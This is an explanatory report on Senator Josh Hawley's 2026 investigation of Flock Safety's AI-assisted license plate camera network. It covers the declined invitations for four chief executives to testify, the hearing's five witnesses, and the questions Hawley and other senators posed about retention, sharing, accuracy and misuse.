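# Josh Hawley's September 2026 call for Flock Safety's CEO to testify before the Senate

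## Flock Safety, its cameras and the Senate subcommittee

On 18 September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, invited Garrett Langley, the chief executive of Flock Safety, to testify about the company, which supplies license plate cameras to police departments across the United States. Langley did not attend the hearing on 23 September. He sent a letter, and Hawley read parts of it aloud. Three other chief executives on Hawley's list also declined, according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026), and the senators heard from five witnesses instead.

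Flock's best-known product is an automated license plate reader (ALPR), a camera with software that reads the plate of each passing vehicle and stores it with the time and place. The technology is older than the company, and *Statement of Chad A. Marlow* (Marlow, 2026), the American Civil Liberties Union's testimony at the hearing, dates its first American use to the late 1990s. Since then, the number of cameras has grown, their records have been pooled, and the software that searches them has changed.

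### One car on the network

A passing vehicle's movement triggers a Flock camera, which takes a picture, usually of the back of the vehicle, and sends it to Flock's servers. According to a Flock Safety product sheet, software there reads the plate and identifies attributes such as make and color. It can also detect distinguishing marks, such as a bumper sticker or a dent. The resulting record contains the plate number, a description of the vehicle, and the date, time and location.

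The record contains no name. The Addison Police Department in Texas tells residents in its *Flock Safety FAQs* that the system collects no personal identifying information, including the driver's identity. That is accurate but incomplete, because an officer with a plate number can look up the vehicle's registered owner.

The software then checks the plate against a "hot list" of wanted or stolen plates. Some of these come from the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database, and customers can add their own. If the pickup's plate appears to match, police receive an alert giving the location. Flock's product sheet shows sample alerts for a stolen vehicle entering a campus and a suspended student doing the same, so alerts are not limited to crime. The FBI database also has an immigration component, as Stanley (2026) points out in *Beware of Other License Plate Surveillance Companies Besides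 Flock*. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) maintains that component, so a local camera can flag cars for federal immigration officers.

Flock keeps records even of vehicles that match nothing, which is most of them, for a period that the customer chooses. The default was 30 days until August 2026, when the company began recommending seven and added an "Evidence Mode" that lets detectives keep particular records for longer. *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Langley argued for the shorter period because over 90% of searches without a full plate happen within a week. Stanley writes that Flock caps retention at one year and says it requires approval from an elected official or governing body for anything beyond the default. However, the contract is what binds, and Gioino cites an audit in which the Los Angeles Police Department's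 inspector general found one agreement under which Flock would retain all data for five years.

Stored records make it possible to look up where a vehicle has been, which is called a historical search. The case Flock's defenders cite most often is the December 2025 shooting at Brown University, which killed two people. Investigators had no name or plate number, only a tip about a gray Nissan with Florida plates. According to Gioino, Providence police searched 30 days of records from more than 70 Flock cameras for that description and found that the car had passed 14 times since the start of the month. The images gave them the plate number, which led to a rental company, and within a week police had traced the suspect to a storage unit in New Hampshire. The search would have failed if the system had kept only scans that matched a hot list, because the car was not on one when it drove by.

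Suppose a detective two states away wants to know about the blue pickup. Network sharing lets one agency search scans made by other agencies' cameras, so the detective can find Tuesday's record without calling the police department that paid for the camera. Flock calls its nationwide version National Lookup, and 75% of its roughly 5,000 police customers take part, according to a company count that Stanley cites. Flock records each query in an audit log, which shows who searched for what, when, and for what stated reason.

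A town that buys cameras and shares their scans is also agreeing to let other agencies search them. In May 2025 a sheriff's deputy in Johnson County, Texas, ran a nationwide Flock search for a woman suspected of having had an abortion. Gioino takes the case from a database kept by the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm. In NPR's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital privacy group, says that a town's cameras can help enforce laws that the town does not have. Sharing also makes scans harder to delete, because a city that erases its own after a week has no obvious way to erase a copy that another agency pulled on day three.

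### What AI adds

Langley has described the technology as simple. "A car drives by, we take a picture," he told a Los Angeles television station, and then the software reads the plate. That is a fair account of the camera, and of plate readers twenty years ago, but it leaves out the search function.

Flock's software lets an officer search from a description, whereas a plain plate reader is of little use without at least part of a plate number. Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* describes a tool that accepts ordinary English, with sample queries such as "dark SUV with rear bumper damage." In a testimonial there, an operator at the Elk Grove, California, police department says a job that used to mean looking through 6,000 hits now brings up three cars. The same query can also run across other agencies' cameras if those agencies have enabled sharing.

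FreeForm can also search for people, and another of Flock's examples is a man in a blue shirt and cowboy hat. These searches run on video feeds, which many customers buy alongside their plate readers. Flock says the searches use no facial recognition, but a search by clothing or build can pick out one person in a small enough area. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found at least hundreds of such searches by police, some of which mentioned the target's race or signs of political affiliation.

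Marlow's testimony goes further. It argues that the sheer number of scans, tens of billions a month, used to protect people because no human staff could sort through them, and that AI has removed that protection. Marlow gives the hypothetical example of an officer asking for the ten most suspicious vehicles that drove to a senator's political event, which is very different from looking for a dented SUV. The example has some basis in Flock Safety's marketing. The company advertises convoy detection, software that notices vehicles traveling together, as an upgrade to its plate readers, and Stanley quotes its offer to "detect patterns of suspicious activity across cities and states." Software of this kind proposes the suspect, whereas an ordinary search begins with a crime and a description.

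### The company

Langley was an electrical engineer in Atlanta when a run of local break-ins, and the police's lack of evidence, gave him the idea for Flock. Nine years ago, he and two former colleagues built the first prototype at his kitchen table in three weeks. Gioino writes that homeowners' associations were the first customers and still made up more than 40% of the business after four years, before police contracts came to dominate. Flock Safety's *Flock LPR* now also lists businesses, apartment complexes, houses of worship and schools as users. Private customers can share their footage with the police, so a historical search may include footage from privately bought cameras.

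Flock told Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) that it has over 120,000 cameras. A crowdsourced map of plate readers from all manufacturers showed more than 137,000 at the end of August. Hawley repeated the company's number in the letter that opened his investigation, which his office published in *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026). He also wrote that the network covers 49 states and makes more than 20 billion vehicle scans a month. Marlow calculates that this is about 57 scans a month for every person in the country. It is also about 5,500 vehicle scans per camera per day.

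Based on the same figures, the pool would hold about 20 billion records at any moment if every customer kept its scans for 30 days. If every customer kept them for seven days, it would hold a little under five billion, which is still more than a dozen for each American.

Investors valued Flock at $3.5 billion in early 2022, $7.5 billion in March 2025 and $8.3 billion in its most recent funding round, which raised $500 million. Annual recurring revenue passed $500 million in the first half of 2026. Marlow blames this money for the spread of the cameras, arguing that venture capital needs growth, which for Flock means more scanning. Hawley likewise warns in his letter that the valuation brings pressure to find new commercial uses for the data. However, Gioino reports that over half of Flock's new revenue now comes from products other than plate readers, including drones, video and gunshot detectors.

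Gioino cites a count of 82 Flock contracts that customers terminated between August 2021 and May 2026, 39 of them in the last five months of that period. Langley replies that the customer base is growing at ten times the rate of loss.

Flock's cameras can be cheap for the buyer. Addison has 65 Flock license plate readers and 20 Flock video cameras, and a grant program to fight motor vehicle crime covers 80% of the cost.

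### Axon, Motorola Solutions and Verkada

Hawley invited the heads of three competitors along with Langley. Roll Call's *Flock cameras controversy set for Senate hearing* (2026) names them: Axon Enterprise's Rick Smith, Verkada's Filip Kaliszan and Motorola Solutions' Greg Brown. Flock's sales material describes rival systems as "local or regional only." For Motorola Solutions, at least, that is wrong. Stanley, who also works for the American Civil Liberties Union and would prefer that cities bought no plate readers at all, compares Flock with its two largest rivals:

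| | Flock | Motorola Solutions | Axon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide search | Yes; agencies can decline to join | Yes; agencies can decline to join | No; departments agree to share one by one |
| Longest retention allowed | One year | No limit | No limit |
| Storage on the police department's own computers | No | No | Available |
| Plain-language AI search | Vehicles and people | Vehicles | Only within case files |

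Unlike the others, Motorola Solutions has a source of scans besides its police customers' cameras. Its commercial unit puts cameras on tow trucks and other fleet vehicles, and the company says it collects 500 million plate reads a month this way. Motorola sells those reads to auto lenders and insurers, and to police for an extra charge. It also has a contract that lets ICE search its database directly. Flock says it has no contract with ICE, although federal agents have accessed its data through cooperative local officers.

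Axon, formerly Taser, dominates the market for police body cameras. It entered the plate reader market late, launching an in-car system in 2021 and fixed cameras in 2025. It presents itself as the more ethical choice and has picked up some of the cities that dropped Flock, the best known being Denver. Denver's new contract keeps scans for 21 days, restricts sharing and bars federal access, though Stanley thinks the city could probably have gotten those terms from any vendor.

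Unlike the other companies' cameras, Verkada's do not feed a national pool, a spokesperson told Roll Call, and each customer sees only what its own system has recorded. If that is right, most of the complaints about network sharing do not apply to Verkada, but complaints about data retention and misuse by a customer's own staff still could.

### The subcommittee

Hawley issued the invitations as chairman of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. Richard Durbin of Illinois is the subcommittee's ranking member, or senior Democrat. The full Judiciary Committee handles federal criminal law and oversees the Justice Department and the FBI. FBI Director Kash Patel answered the full committee's questions about plate readers in the same week that Hawley sent his invitations. Patel said that local jurisdictions put up the cameras and that the FBI works with them case by case.

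The subcommittee can hold hearings, ask for documents and build a case for legislation, but it doesn't regulate Flock. Hawley has interpreted its remit broadly. On 4 August it held a hearing on surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set what each shopper pays, according to Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *ICYMI* (2026). No federal statute deals specifically with police use of plate readers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate* (2026). General laws on investigations apply, together with a patchwork of state rules.

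The Flock investigation began three weeks later, with Hawley's letter to Langley of 26 August. In early September, Hawley extended it to the three competitors, as *Hawley Expands Investigation into Surveillance Cameras, Warns Flock Competitors* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2026) announced. Flock "does not stand alone in this industry," Hawley (2026) wrote to Axon's chief executive. The letter to Langley was only a request, as *Scoop* (Solender, 2026) noted when it was sent, and so was the call to testify. A witness can refuse an invitation without legal penalty, whereas a subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents.

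## The invitation of 18 September and the hearing of 23 September

Hawley asked Flock for documents before he asked Langley, its chief executive, to testify. His letter of 26 August included an annex of written questions and document requests, and gave Langley until 8 September to respond. On 3 September he sent similar letters to Axon, Motorola Solutions and Verkada, with a deadline of 16 September. Hawley questioned Langley about how Flock's business works but made no formal accusation. In *Why I Am Investigating Flock*, an op-ed on his Senate website, he wrote that he did not know whether the company had broken the law.

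Several governors had also called for investigations into the handling of camera data, and in the week of 14 September two Democratic senators, Adam Schiff of California and Ron Wyden of Oregon, wrote to Langley about misuse of the system. Roll Call cites an August poll by Data for Progress in which 41% of respondents had an unfavorable view of Flock cameras. The share was almost the same among Democrats (40%) and Republicans (39%), which is unusual for a policing question and may help explain why Democrats were willing to join Hawley.

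### The announcement

Hawley announced the hearing on Friday 18 September, five days ahead. Fox News' *Flock CEO, tech rivals called to testify before senators* (2026), online before nine that morning, gave the hearing's date and title and named the four chief executives. Unless the companies had heard privately beforehand, the executives had a weekend and two full working days to rearrange their plans and prepare.

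In a statement to Fox News, Hawley said he was investigating who has access to Americans' data and what the companies do with it. "Americans deserve answers," he wrote on social media. He did not say whether any of the four had agreed to come.

None of the executives had to testify. The Fox News headline says they were "called to testify," but the article itself says Hawley invited them. *Sen. Josh Hawley invites Flock surveillance company CEOs to testify*, a report by the Kansas City station KSHB (Ledonne, 2026), also says this. People often describe the episode as a demand, probably because Hawley's office said in August that he was "demanding" answers from Langley, and Solender used the same verb about the documents.

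The invitation also appears to have been Hawley's alone. Roll Call and Fox News name no other senator behind it, and his office published the September letter to Motorola Solutions with only his signature. Durbin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, took part in the hearing and shared much of Hawley's concern, but neither outlet says he helped invite the executives.

Hawley invited the chief executives of four companies but named only Flock in the hearing's title, "Always Watching: Flock's Nationwide AI Surveillance Network." Had the other three attended, they would have been answering questions at a hearing about a competitor. Ledonne's report also uses Flock's name for the whole category, describing license plate readers in general as "commonly known as Flock cameras."

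### The replies

All four stayed away, but they did not all handle it the same way.

| Company | Chief executive invited | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | Garrett Langley | Declined; the company did not answer Roll Call's request for comment |
| Axon Enterprise | Rick Smith | Declined; the company did not answer Roll Call's request for comment |
| Motorola Solutions | Greg Brown | Declined; the company did not answer Roll Call's request for comment |
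| Verkada | Filip Kaliszan | Could not attend, according to a spokesperson, who said the company was providing information to the subcommittee |

Verkada had an answer by late afternoon on the day of the announcement and was the only one of the four to discuss the invitation with Roll Call. The spokesperson's statement, as Roll Call reports it, gives no reason why Kaliszan was unavailable.

Roll Call's report of the hearing and the other detailed account, *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network* (Figueroa, 2026), also give no reason for Langley's absence. Flock did not respond to Figueroa either. Two possible factors, both guesses, are the short notice and the prospect of sitting on live video, at a hearing named after his company, alongside a woman who had gone to jail after police used one of Flock's pictures.

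Flock had already been willing to appear before lawmakers alongside a critic. On 9 August its director of government affairs, Kevin Kane, briefed a joint committee of West Virginia legislators, according to the West Virginia Legislature's *Interim Report* (2026). The other presenter was Alasdair Whitney of the Institute for Justice, which has challenged the technology on constitutional grounds. Whitney was also one of the five witnesses at the Senate hearing about six weeks later. For that hearing, however, Hawley had asked for Flock's chief executive rather than a government affairs director.

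### The five witnesses

The hearing was scheduled for 2:30 p.m. in the Dirksen Senate Office Building. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Always Watching* (2026), the official page for the hearing, lists five witnesses, none of them from the four companies.

Lindsey Isaacs, of Palm Coast, Florida, spoke on her own behalf, and the committee listed her as a "Wrongfully Accused Driver." After a Flock camera photographed her car about three miles from a crash that killed three people, police had arrested her over the crash, and she spent 13 days in jail. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

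Ross Teeple, the sheriff of Pinal County, Arizona, was the only witness from law enforcement. He was a former Flock customer who had earlier praised the cameras. Weiss (2026), in *Pinal County scraps Flock camera contract over 'serious Fourth Amendment concerns'*, reported that Teeple told county leaders on 5 August that he was pulling out of the network. He thought the cameras' threat to the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches outweighed any benefit.

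Two witnesses represented advocacy organizations. Whitney, legislative counsel at the Institute for Justice, urged Congress to legislate. His organization had published a revised model bill on surveillance data that month. Chad Marlow is senior policy counsel at the American Civil Liberties Union.

Benn Jordan, a cybersecurity engineer from Atlanta who has used his YouTube channel to raise awareness of surveillance cameras, appeared on his own behalf. He spoke about the security of Flock's data storage, which he thought was inadequate, though he said the company seemed to have taken the problem more seriously recently.

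All five witnesses had a complaint about Flock or the rules that govern it. The panel did not include a police chief who still uses the cameras or an investigator from a case like the Brown University shooting. The executives who refused to attend would have supplied some of that perspective, so their absence explains part of the imbalance. But Flock has roughly 5,000 police customers, so a satisfied one should have been easy to find.

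### The session

According to news reports, at least four senators attended the hearing: Republicans Hawley and Katie Britt of Alabama, and Democrats Durbin and Cory Booker of New Jersey. Others may have attended without being mentioned in the reports.

Hawley presented the hearing as an attempt to understand a surveillance network that seemed to be spreading across the country. He told anyone who had not heard of Flock that "Flock's probably heard of you," and added that everyone in the room was surely in the database. He said he was most troubled that the cameras record people who have done nothing wrong, which he compared to treating every citizen as a criminal.

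Durbin was more measured, saying that license plate readers have long collected tolls but that the number of cameras and the amount of information they gather have changed. He thought privacy and security could be balanced and that Congress should lead the effort. Earlier that week, Britt and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, had written to the Justice Department about misuse of plate reader data. At the hearing, Britt said that in Alabama she had seen the cameras help save people in danger and had also seen people abuse them. Hers is one of the few favorable remarks about the technology in either account.

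Hawley told the hearing that he had invited Flock's chief executive, Langley, but that Langley had not appeared. Reporting for the Fox station in Atlanta, where Flock began, DiRienzo (2026) called the absent chief executives "no-shows" in *Senate hearing targets Flock Safety as officers face misuse charges*. Roll Call reported Langley's refusal directly under its headline. Figueroa mentions only Flock's empty seat, so Axon, Motorola Solutions and Verkada drew less attention for staying away.

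The absences mattered most when the senators discussed the companies' own conduct. Robles (2026) reported in *Flock camera systems receive bipartisan scrutiny from senators* that Hawley criticized the manufacturers for leaving it to their customers to catch wrongdoing. That criticism covers the whole industry, and no one from the industry was there to answer it.

Teeple testified that some of his constituents worried that Flock's pictures could identify people, so he asked the company. He said Flock told him the resolution was too low to recognize anyone, yet he was looking at pictures in which he could. Teeple said he had met with "too much disinformation from them and dishonesty," and the charge made a headline in his home state of Arizona, *Pinal County sheriff accuses Flock of ‘dishonesty’ about its cameras* (Chenoweth, 2026). The accusation is serious, but it rests on one customer's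 memory of a private exchange. If Langley had attended, a senator could have asked him what Flock's staff told the sheriff and whether it was true.

Isaacs testified that she spent her first three days in jail in solitary confinement and the next ten in another maximum-security unit. She said the camera's picture "became part of an investigation that ultimately led to my arrest," which allows for mistakes by the police as well as by the technology. The senators speculated that inaccurate information from the cameras could lead to more false accusations.

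Booker asked whether the cameras could track women in states with strict abortion laws. Marlow answered that it would be easy, and the Texas deputy's nationwide search in 2025 suggests he was right. Hawley agreed with Booker and asked how hard it would be to build a database of people who attend gun shows. Marlow said abortion patients and gun owners were "part of the same community" where mass surveillance is concerned. Figueroa's account includes no instance of police compiling a list of gun show visitors. Hawley said that with this much data available, the temptation to use it would be "absolutely incredible, if not irresistible."

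## What Hawley and other senators asked Flock, and why

Over four weeks, Hawley made his case against Flock's network in his 26 August letter to Langley, in an op-ed two days later, and at the hearing. Solender, who broke the news of the letter, called the investigation the highest level of backlash the cameras had yet drawn. Most of the argument is in the letter. In the annex, Hawley asks ten questions and makes twelve document requests, covering the facts he would need to support it.

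### Hawley's argument

Hawley wrote to Langley that nearly all the people in Flock's database "did nothing wrong." *Hawley Op-Ed* (Hawley, 2026), which ran in The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, describes them as regular folks driving to work, to church or to pick up their kids. That is hard to dispute. Flock has a record of drivers before anyone has a reason to suspect them. A police officer standing at an intersection also sees mostly innocent drivers, and few people mind, but the officer forgets them.

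Hawley next objects to towns sharing their camera data across a network. He has no objection to "discrete local investigations," such as a town using 20 cameras to deal with burglaries. However, sharing turns thousands of such purchases into what he calls a national database. No town council voted on that combined network, though each purchase may be sensible.

"Congress never authorized the network your industry has built," Hawley wrote in the letter, which his office published. Neither companies nor cities need permission from Congress to sell or buy cameras, so the sentence proves little if taken literally. It makes more sense as a point about who decided. City councils, county boards and homeowners' associations approved the cameras, and each could weigh the effects only within its own borders. Congress is the only legislature whose territory covers the whole network, and it has not written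 rules for it.

Hawley says Flock's internal policies are "in practice, the only safeguards" for hundreds of millions of people. In August, for example, Flock recommended a shorter retention period, but no national law required it to, and the company could lengthen the period again. Hawley wants legal protections that apply to every company and outlast the current chief executives.

Hawley's "only" is too strong, even with the hedge, because some states have their own rules for plate readers. *Sen. Schiff questions Flock Safety over ICE access* (Coffey, 2026) reports that California bars local police from sharing plate data with ICE and other federal agencies, although compliance has been inconsistent. Another California statute requires anyone operating a plate reader system to maintain reasonable security. *Senator Britt pushes for DOJ oversight of Flock cameras* (Knowles, 2026) reports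 that Alabama requires access logs and restricts commercial use of the data, but lets agencies keep it for up to five years. Hawley's claim is more accurate for nationwide searches than for a single town's cameras, because one state's rules do not bind an officer searching from another. He also concedes in the op-ed that older federal statutes may apply and that the Fourth Amendment's limits are unsettled. He bases his constitutional point on *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 Supreme Court ruling on phone location records.

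The op-ed also draws a comparison with 1761, when James Otis, a Boston lawyer, challenged writs of assistance in court. The writs gave customs officers almost unlimited authority to search for smuggled goods. Otis did not stop them, but John Adams later traced American independence to his argument. Hawley stresses that Otis accepted the need for searches and objected only to search authority without limiting rules.

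The comparison fits the search tool better than the camera. The cameras record plates that drivers have to display in public, while customs officers used the writs to enter private buildings. But an officer who can look up where any car has been without going to a judge has something in common with a customs officer holding a general writ. How similar they are depends on what the officer has to show before searching, which Hawley asked Flock about.

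Hawley does not call for a ban on the cameras in either the letter or the op-ed. He told Langley, "I want law enforcement to have tools to catch offenders," and repeated the line to Axon's chief executive. In the op-ed, he says cameras can help recover stolen cars, find missing children and catch fleeing criminals.

The search for the Brown University suspect's car depended on the kind of record-keeping Hawley objects to. Any rule that satisfied him would still have to settle how many days records may be kept and what an officer must show before searching them.

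### Searches, retention and misuse

Hawley labeled his ten questions "interrogatories," a litigation term for questions the other side must answer, but Flock was not required to answer his. The wording quoted below comes from the matching annex that Hawley sent to Axon on 2 September. In it, he asks for information going back to January 2021. He also asks a company that declines to answer a question to say why, and a company that lacks the information to describe its efforts to get it.

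Hawley first asked under what conditions customers can search a whole state or the whole country, and whether those features are on by default. About 75% of Flock's police customers take part in National Lookup. A full answer would show residents whether those departments deliberately chose to share or whether many of them never changed a setting. It would also help Congress decide whether requiring departments to opt in would change much.

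On retention, Hawley asked for the default period for each type of data, every change since 2021 with its date and reason, and the longest period a customer may choose. He also asked whether customers need Flock's approval to keep data beyond the default, and how many keep it longer. That last number may be the most useful, because seven days is only a recommendation and the database shrinks only if customers adopt it. The answer should also explain how a one-year cap is consistent with the Los Angeles agreement, which provided for five years. The reasons for each change would also be interesting, since Langley defends the shorter period with evidence about when detectives search, but Flock announced it during a public backlash.

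The matching document request also covers backups and "derived data such as vehicle fingerprints or model embeddings." An embedding is a list of numbers that software computes from an image to compare it with other images. If Flock deleted a photograph but kept its embedding, it might still be able to recognize the car. In that case, a retention period that covered only photographs would offer less protection than most people assume.

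Hawley also asked for the number of confirmed cases of misuse in each year, and whether Flock's own monitoring, the customer or a third party first identified each one. Outsiders can count only the cases that become public, so Flock's figures could be much larger than theirs, though they would still omit misuse that nobody has caught. The total would be hard to interpret, because a rising count could reflect more misuse or better auditing. Knowing who found each case would be more informative, because if customers and outsiders found nearly all of them, Flock's monitoring contributes little. Hawley seems to suspect this, since he stresses that a private citizen, not an audit, exposed a Milwaukee officer who had searched for his girlfriend's plate.

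Hawley asked about search reasons because the same officer had typed "investigation" every time. He wanted to know whether a search goes through if the user enters that word or leaves the field blank, whether the software checks the reason against any outside record, and whether a supervisor has to approve it. In an October 2025 letter to Langley, Wyden had written that by default the police enter their reason in a text box. If the box accepts any text, the audit log shows only what an officer chose to type. Requiring a genuine case number would let an auditor match each search to a case and look into the ones that don't match.

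A related question is which search purposes Flock forbids, and whether the company has assessed how easily users can get around the restrictions. After Wyden's staff met with the company in 2025, Flock agreed to apply filters to Oregon's data that it was already using in Illinois, California, Colorado and Washington. The filters were supposed to block out-of-state police searches related to abortion or immigration, but Wyden's office later concluded that they were easy to circumvent. A filter that relies on the stated reason for a search will stop only officers who state it truthfully. Flock's answer would show whether it knew about this weakness when it offered Oregon the filters.

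### Accuracy

Hawley asked Flock for its measured accuracy rate "at the level of a complete and correctly attributed vehicle identification," and for the testing behind it. Without that definition, a company could report how often its software reads a single character correctly, which would be a higher figure. If the software reads each character correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it reads a whole seven-character plate correctly only about 93% of the time (0.99⁷ ≈ 0.93).

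He also asked how often alerts are wrong. This can be very different from the error rate across all cars, because wanted cars are rare. Suppose a million cars pass a set of cameras and 100 of them are on the hot list. The software catches all 100 but also wrongly matches 200 others. It is wrong about only one car in 5,000, but two-thirds of its alerts are wrong. So a vendor could truthfully advertise very high accuracy even if most of the alerts a police department receives are wrong. Hawley cites a California department that found 71% of its alerts were wrong.

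A good answer would separate errors caused by software misreading a plate from those caused by matching a correctly read plate to an out-of-date hot list. Flock can fix the misreads, but keeping a hot list current depends largely on whoever maintains it.

Isaacs's arrest fits neither category well. According to Hawley's letter, investigators searched for a vehicle description and then arrested an owner. A test of plate reading would not catch that kind of error. But Hawley also requested all documents about any stop, detention or arrest of the wrong person, which should include her case if Flock has records of it.

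### Other data, logins and biometrics

Hawley also asked what Flock's devices capture besides plates. His list includes still images, video, audio, wireless signals and biometric identifiers, and he asked when the company began capturing each one and whether customers can decline it. Phones and many cars emit wireless signals that can carry an identifying code, so a roadside sensor could in principle link a car to the phone inside it, though Hawley did not accuse Flock of doing this. The dates would show how far the product had moved beyond plate reading by the time a given town signed its contract, and the answer about declining would show whether a town can still buy plate reading alone.

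Flock's plate records contain no names, but a data broker's file could supply a driver's name, address and relatives without an officer having to look up the registration. Hawley asked for every external source that the company connects to its records, including commercial data brokers and public records aggregators. He also asked whether the company had ever "ingested, licensed, evaluated, or tested" data from a security breach. That wording is broad enough that a company would have to disclose experimenting with stolen data even if it then dropped the idea.

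He asked whether all users must use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and when it became mandatory. In November 2025, Sen. Ron Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, asked the Federal Trade Commission, which polices companies' security practices, to investigate Flock for not requiring its police customers to use it. According to *Wyden, Krishnamoorthi Urge FTC to Investigate Surveillance Tech Company*, from Wyden's office, Flock had no such requirement, and thieves had obtained passwords for at least 35 customer accounts. The two lawmakers called the company's attitude toward cybersecurity "cavalier."

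The date matters for investigating misuse as well as hacking. An audit log identifies the account that ran a search, but anyone with a stolen password could search under an officer's name. Knowing the date would help investigators judge how far to trust the older logs.

Finally, Hawley asked whether the company is capable of tracking individuals biometrically, meaning by physical traits such as the face, and what physical or technical limits exist. Flock says its searches for people use no facial recognition, but that does not answer whether the company could add it. If the cameras cannot capture enough detail to recognize a face, Flock would have to replace equipment to add the feature. If the company has chosen not to offer it, the limit is another internal policy it can revise. If Teeple is right that he could recognize people in Flock's pictures, low resolution offers little protection.

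### Contracts, investors and lobbying

Seven of the twelve document requests cover the same topics as the questions: retention, sharing, search reasons, misuse, accuracy, security and data other than license plates. The security request also covers access by staff or contractors outside the United States. Hawley cites reporting in the op-ed that Flock used gig workers in the Philippines to classify camera data.

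The other five go further:

- **Access:** the vetting, training and written policies that an agency needs before it can use the system, and any waivers of those requirements.
- **Placement:** where cameras go, and whether local governments or the public had notice or a say beforehand.
- **Recording:** when devices record or transmit, who can switch them off, and whether the system logs the change.
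- **Contracts:** agreements with government customers, price lists, pilot programs, discounted or donated equipment, and help with grant applications.
- **Money:** investors with more than 5% of any class of equity, revenue from government funds, federal grants that customers have used, lobbying spending and political contributions.

The placement and contract files would be most revealing if read together. They could show whether cameras went up under free trials before elected officials had voted on them, and how often grants made the price too low for anyone to object.

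The request about funding could complicate Hawley's argument. If federal grants paid for a large share of the cameras, Congress has been helping to fund a network that he says it never authorized. But Congress could also easily influence the network by attaching conditions to those grants. The question about ownership is more useful to ask of Flock than of Axon or Motorola Solutions, which are publicly traded, so their large shareholders are already disclosed.

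No company could realistically have produced all of this on time. Hawley defined "document" to include emails, Signal messages, source code, board minutes and drafts, and he wanted everything on any known or suspected misuse since 2021. Flock had 13 days, including Labor Day weekend. But the letter invited Langley to discuss the scope, so Hawley may have expected to settle for less.

Hawley told Langley that Americans want a full accounting of how companies store or sell their data, and he wrote in the op-ed that he had asked who, if anyone, was buying it. But none of the ten questions in the annex directly addresses whether the company sells data. The subject comes up only in the requests for documents about data sharing and revenue, where a company could bury the answer in thousands of pages.

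More strangely, Hawley's letter to Motorola Solutions, published by his office, does not mention that Motorola sells plate reads to private companies, even though such sales are just the kind of business he says he worries about. All the cases of misuse and error in that letter and in the letter to Axon involve Flock. Hawley had reason to ask the competitors the same questions, but he offered no evidence that their customers had misused their systems.

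### The other senators

Semafor's *Politicians criticize Flock cameras ahead of midterms* (2026), published on the day of Hawley's letter, named Senator Bernie Sanders among the politicians who had attacked the company in August and suggested that the cameras could become an issue in the midterm elections. The senators who got involved did not all have the same concern.

Durbin treats the issue as a trade-off between privacy and security. At the hearing, according to Roll Call, he noted that the Constitution does not explicitly mention privacy and that courts have inferred its protection. Hawley spoke instead of enforcing the Bill of Rights "no matter what the technology is." In practice they may support similar rules, since Hawley also wants the police to keep their tools. But weighing privacy against security requires evidence about both, and the questions in the annex are mainly about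 privacy. None covers how often a search helps solve a crime or find a missing person. Without that information, it is hard to say how much a shorter retention period or a stricter search rule would hinder police work.

Schiff and Wyden focused on abortion and immigration. *Sen. Wyden presses Flock CEO over allegations of surveillance platform abuse* (Porter, 2026) reports that they asked Langley in a letter about unauthorized surveillance, including immigration-related searches and the tracking of people seeking reproductive health care. In the letter, quoted by Roll Call, they asked what Flock was doing to "prevent system misuse of any kind." Schiff also questioned Flock about ICE's access to plate databases, a pointed issue in California because the state bans such sharing.

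For them, misuse includes searches that an officer's own department may have approved, such as a Texas deputy's search for a woman who had an abortion or a local officer's plate search for ICE. Better auditing would not stop these searches, because the supervisor reviewing the log might see nothing wrong. Stopping them would require restricting what other agencies can search for, or whether they can search at all.

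Hawley's annex does not mention abortion or immigration. His questions about purpose restrictions and his request for documents on sharing with federal agencies would cover much of the same material, but Flock could answer the questions without discussing either subject. This wording may have made it easier for a Republican chairman to investigate Flock without starting an argument about immigration enforcement.

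Wyden had also given up on voluntary fixes well before Hawley got involved. He had obtained a promise from Flock, then found that it didn't protect people as he had expected. In October 2025 he wrote to Langley, "Abuse of Flock cameras is inevitable," and added that Flock took no responsibility for preventing or detecting it (Sen. Ron Wyden's office, 2025). Wyden's experience probably supports Hawley's view of company policies better than anything in Hawley's own letter.

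In 2025, Reps. Raja Krishnamoorthi and Robert Garcia, a California Democrat, began a House inquiry after 404 Media reported on the Texas abortion search and on local police running searches for ICE. They asked for a full accounting of National Lookup searches involving the terms "abortion," "ICE" or "CBP" (Customs and Border Protection), according to Krishnamoorthi's office.

On 22 September, the day before the hearing, Britt and Warnock wrote to Attorney General Todd Blanche, rather than to Flock, about police officers who use plate readers for personal ends. Reason's *As police misuse flock cameras, 2 senators from opposite parties demand more* (2026) reports that Heritage Action, a conservative advocacy group, scores Britt's voting record at 78% and Warnock's at zero. But both their states rank high in plate readers per capita, with Georgia first in the country and Alabama sixth.

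The letter opens with the benefits, which include investigating violent crime and finding missing and abducted people. The senators then cite at least 50 officers whom authorities have charged with misuse or who face accusations of it. At least 30 of the cases involve alleged stalking of current, former or prospective partners. They asked the Justice Department for:

- guidance to state and local police on preventing misuse
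- the amount of federal money that has gone toward plate readers
- the oversight attached to those grants and the training that recipients get
- whether federal agencies have audited their own systems for unauthorized searches

They set a deadline of 21 October. They suggested safeguards that would leave the network in place: tighter access controls, auditing, review by supervisors, and consequences for deliberate misuse, including dismissal or prosecution. Britt said she supported the technology's aim and that sensible safeguards could prevent misuse by "a small number of bad actors."

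Britt and Hawley disagree about the problem, though both are Republicans worried about the same cameras. If the trouble is a few bad officers, better logins, audits and punishments could largely solve it without shrinking the database. Hawley's main complaint would still apply if every officer followed the rules, because the network would still hold billions of records on people who had done nothing wrong. Britt could cite fewer stalking cases as success, while Hawley would want to see less data or firmer legal limits on searching it.

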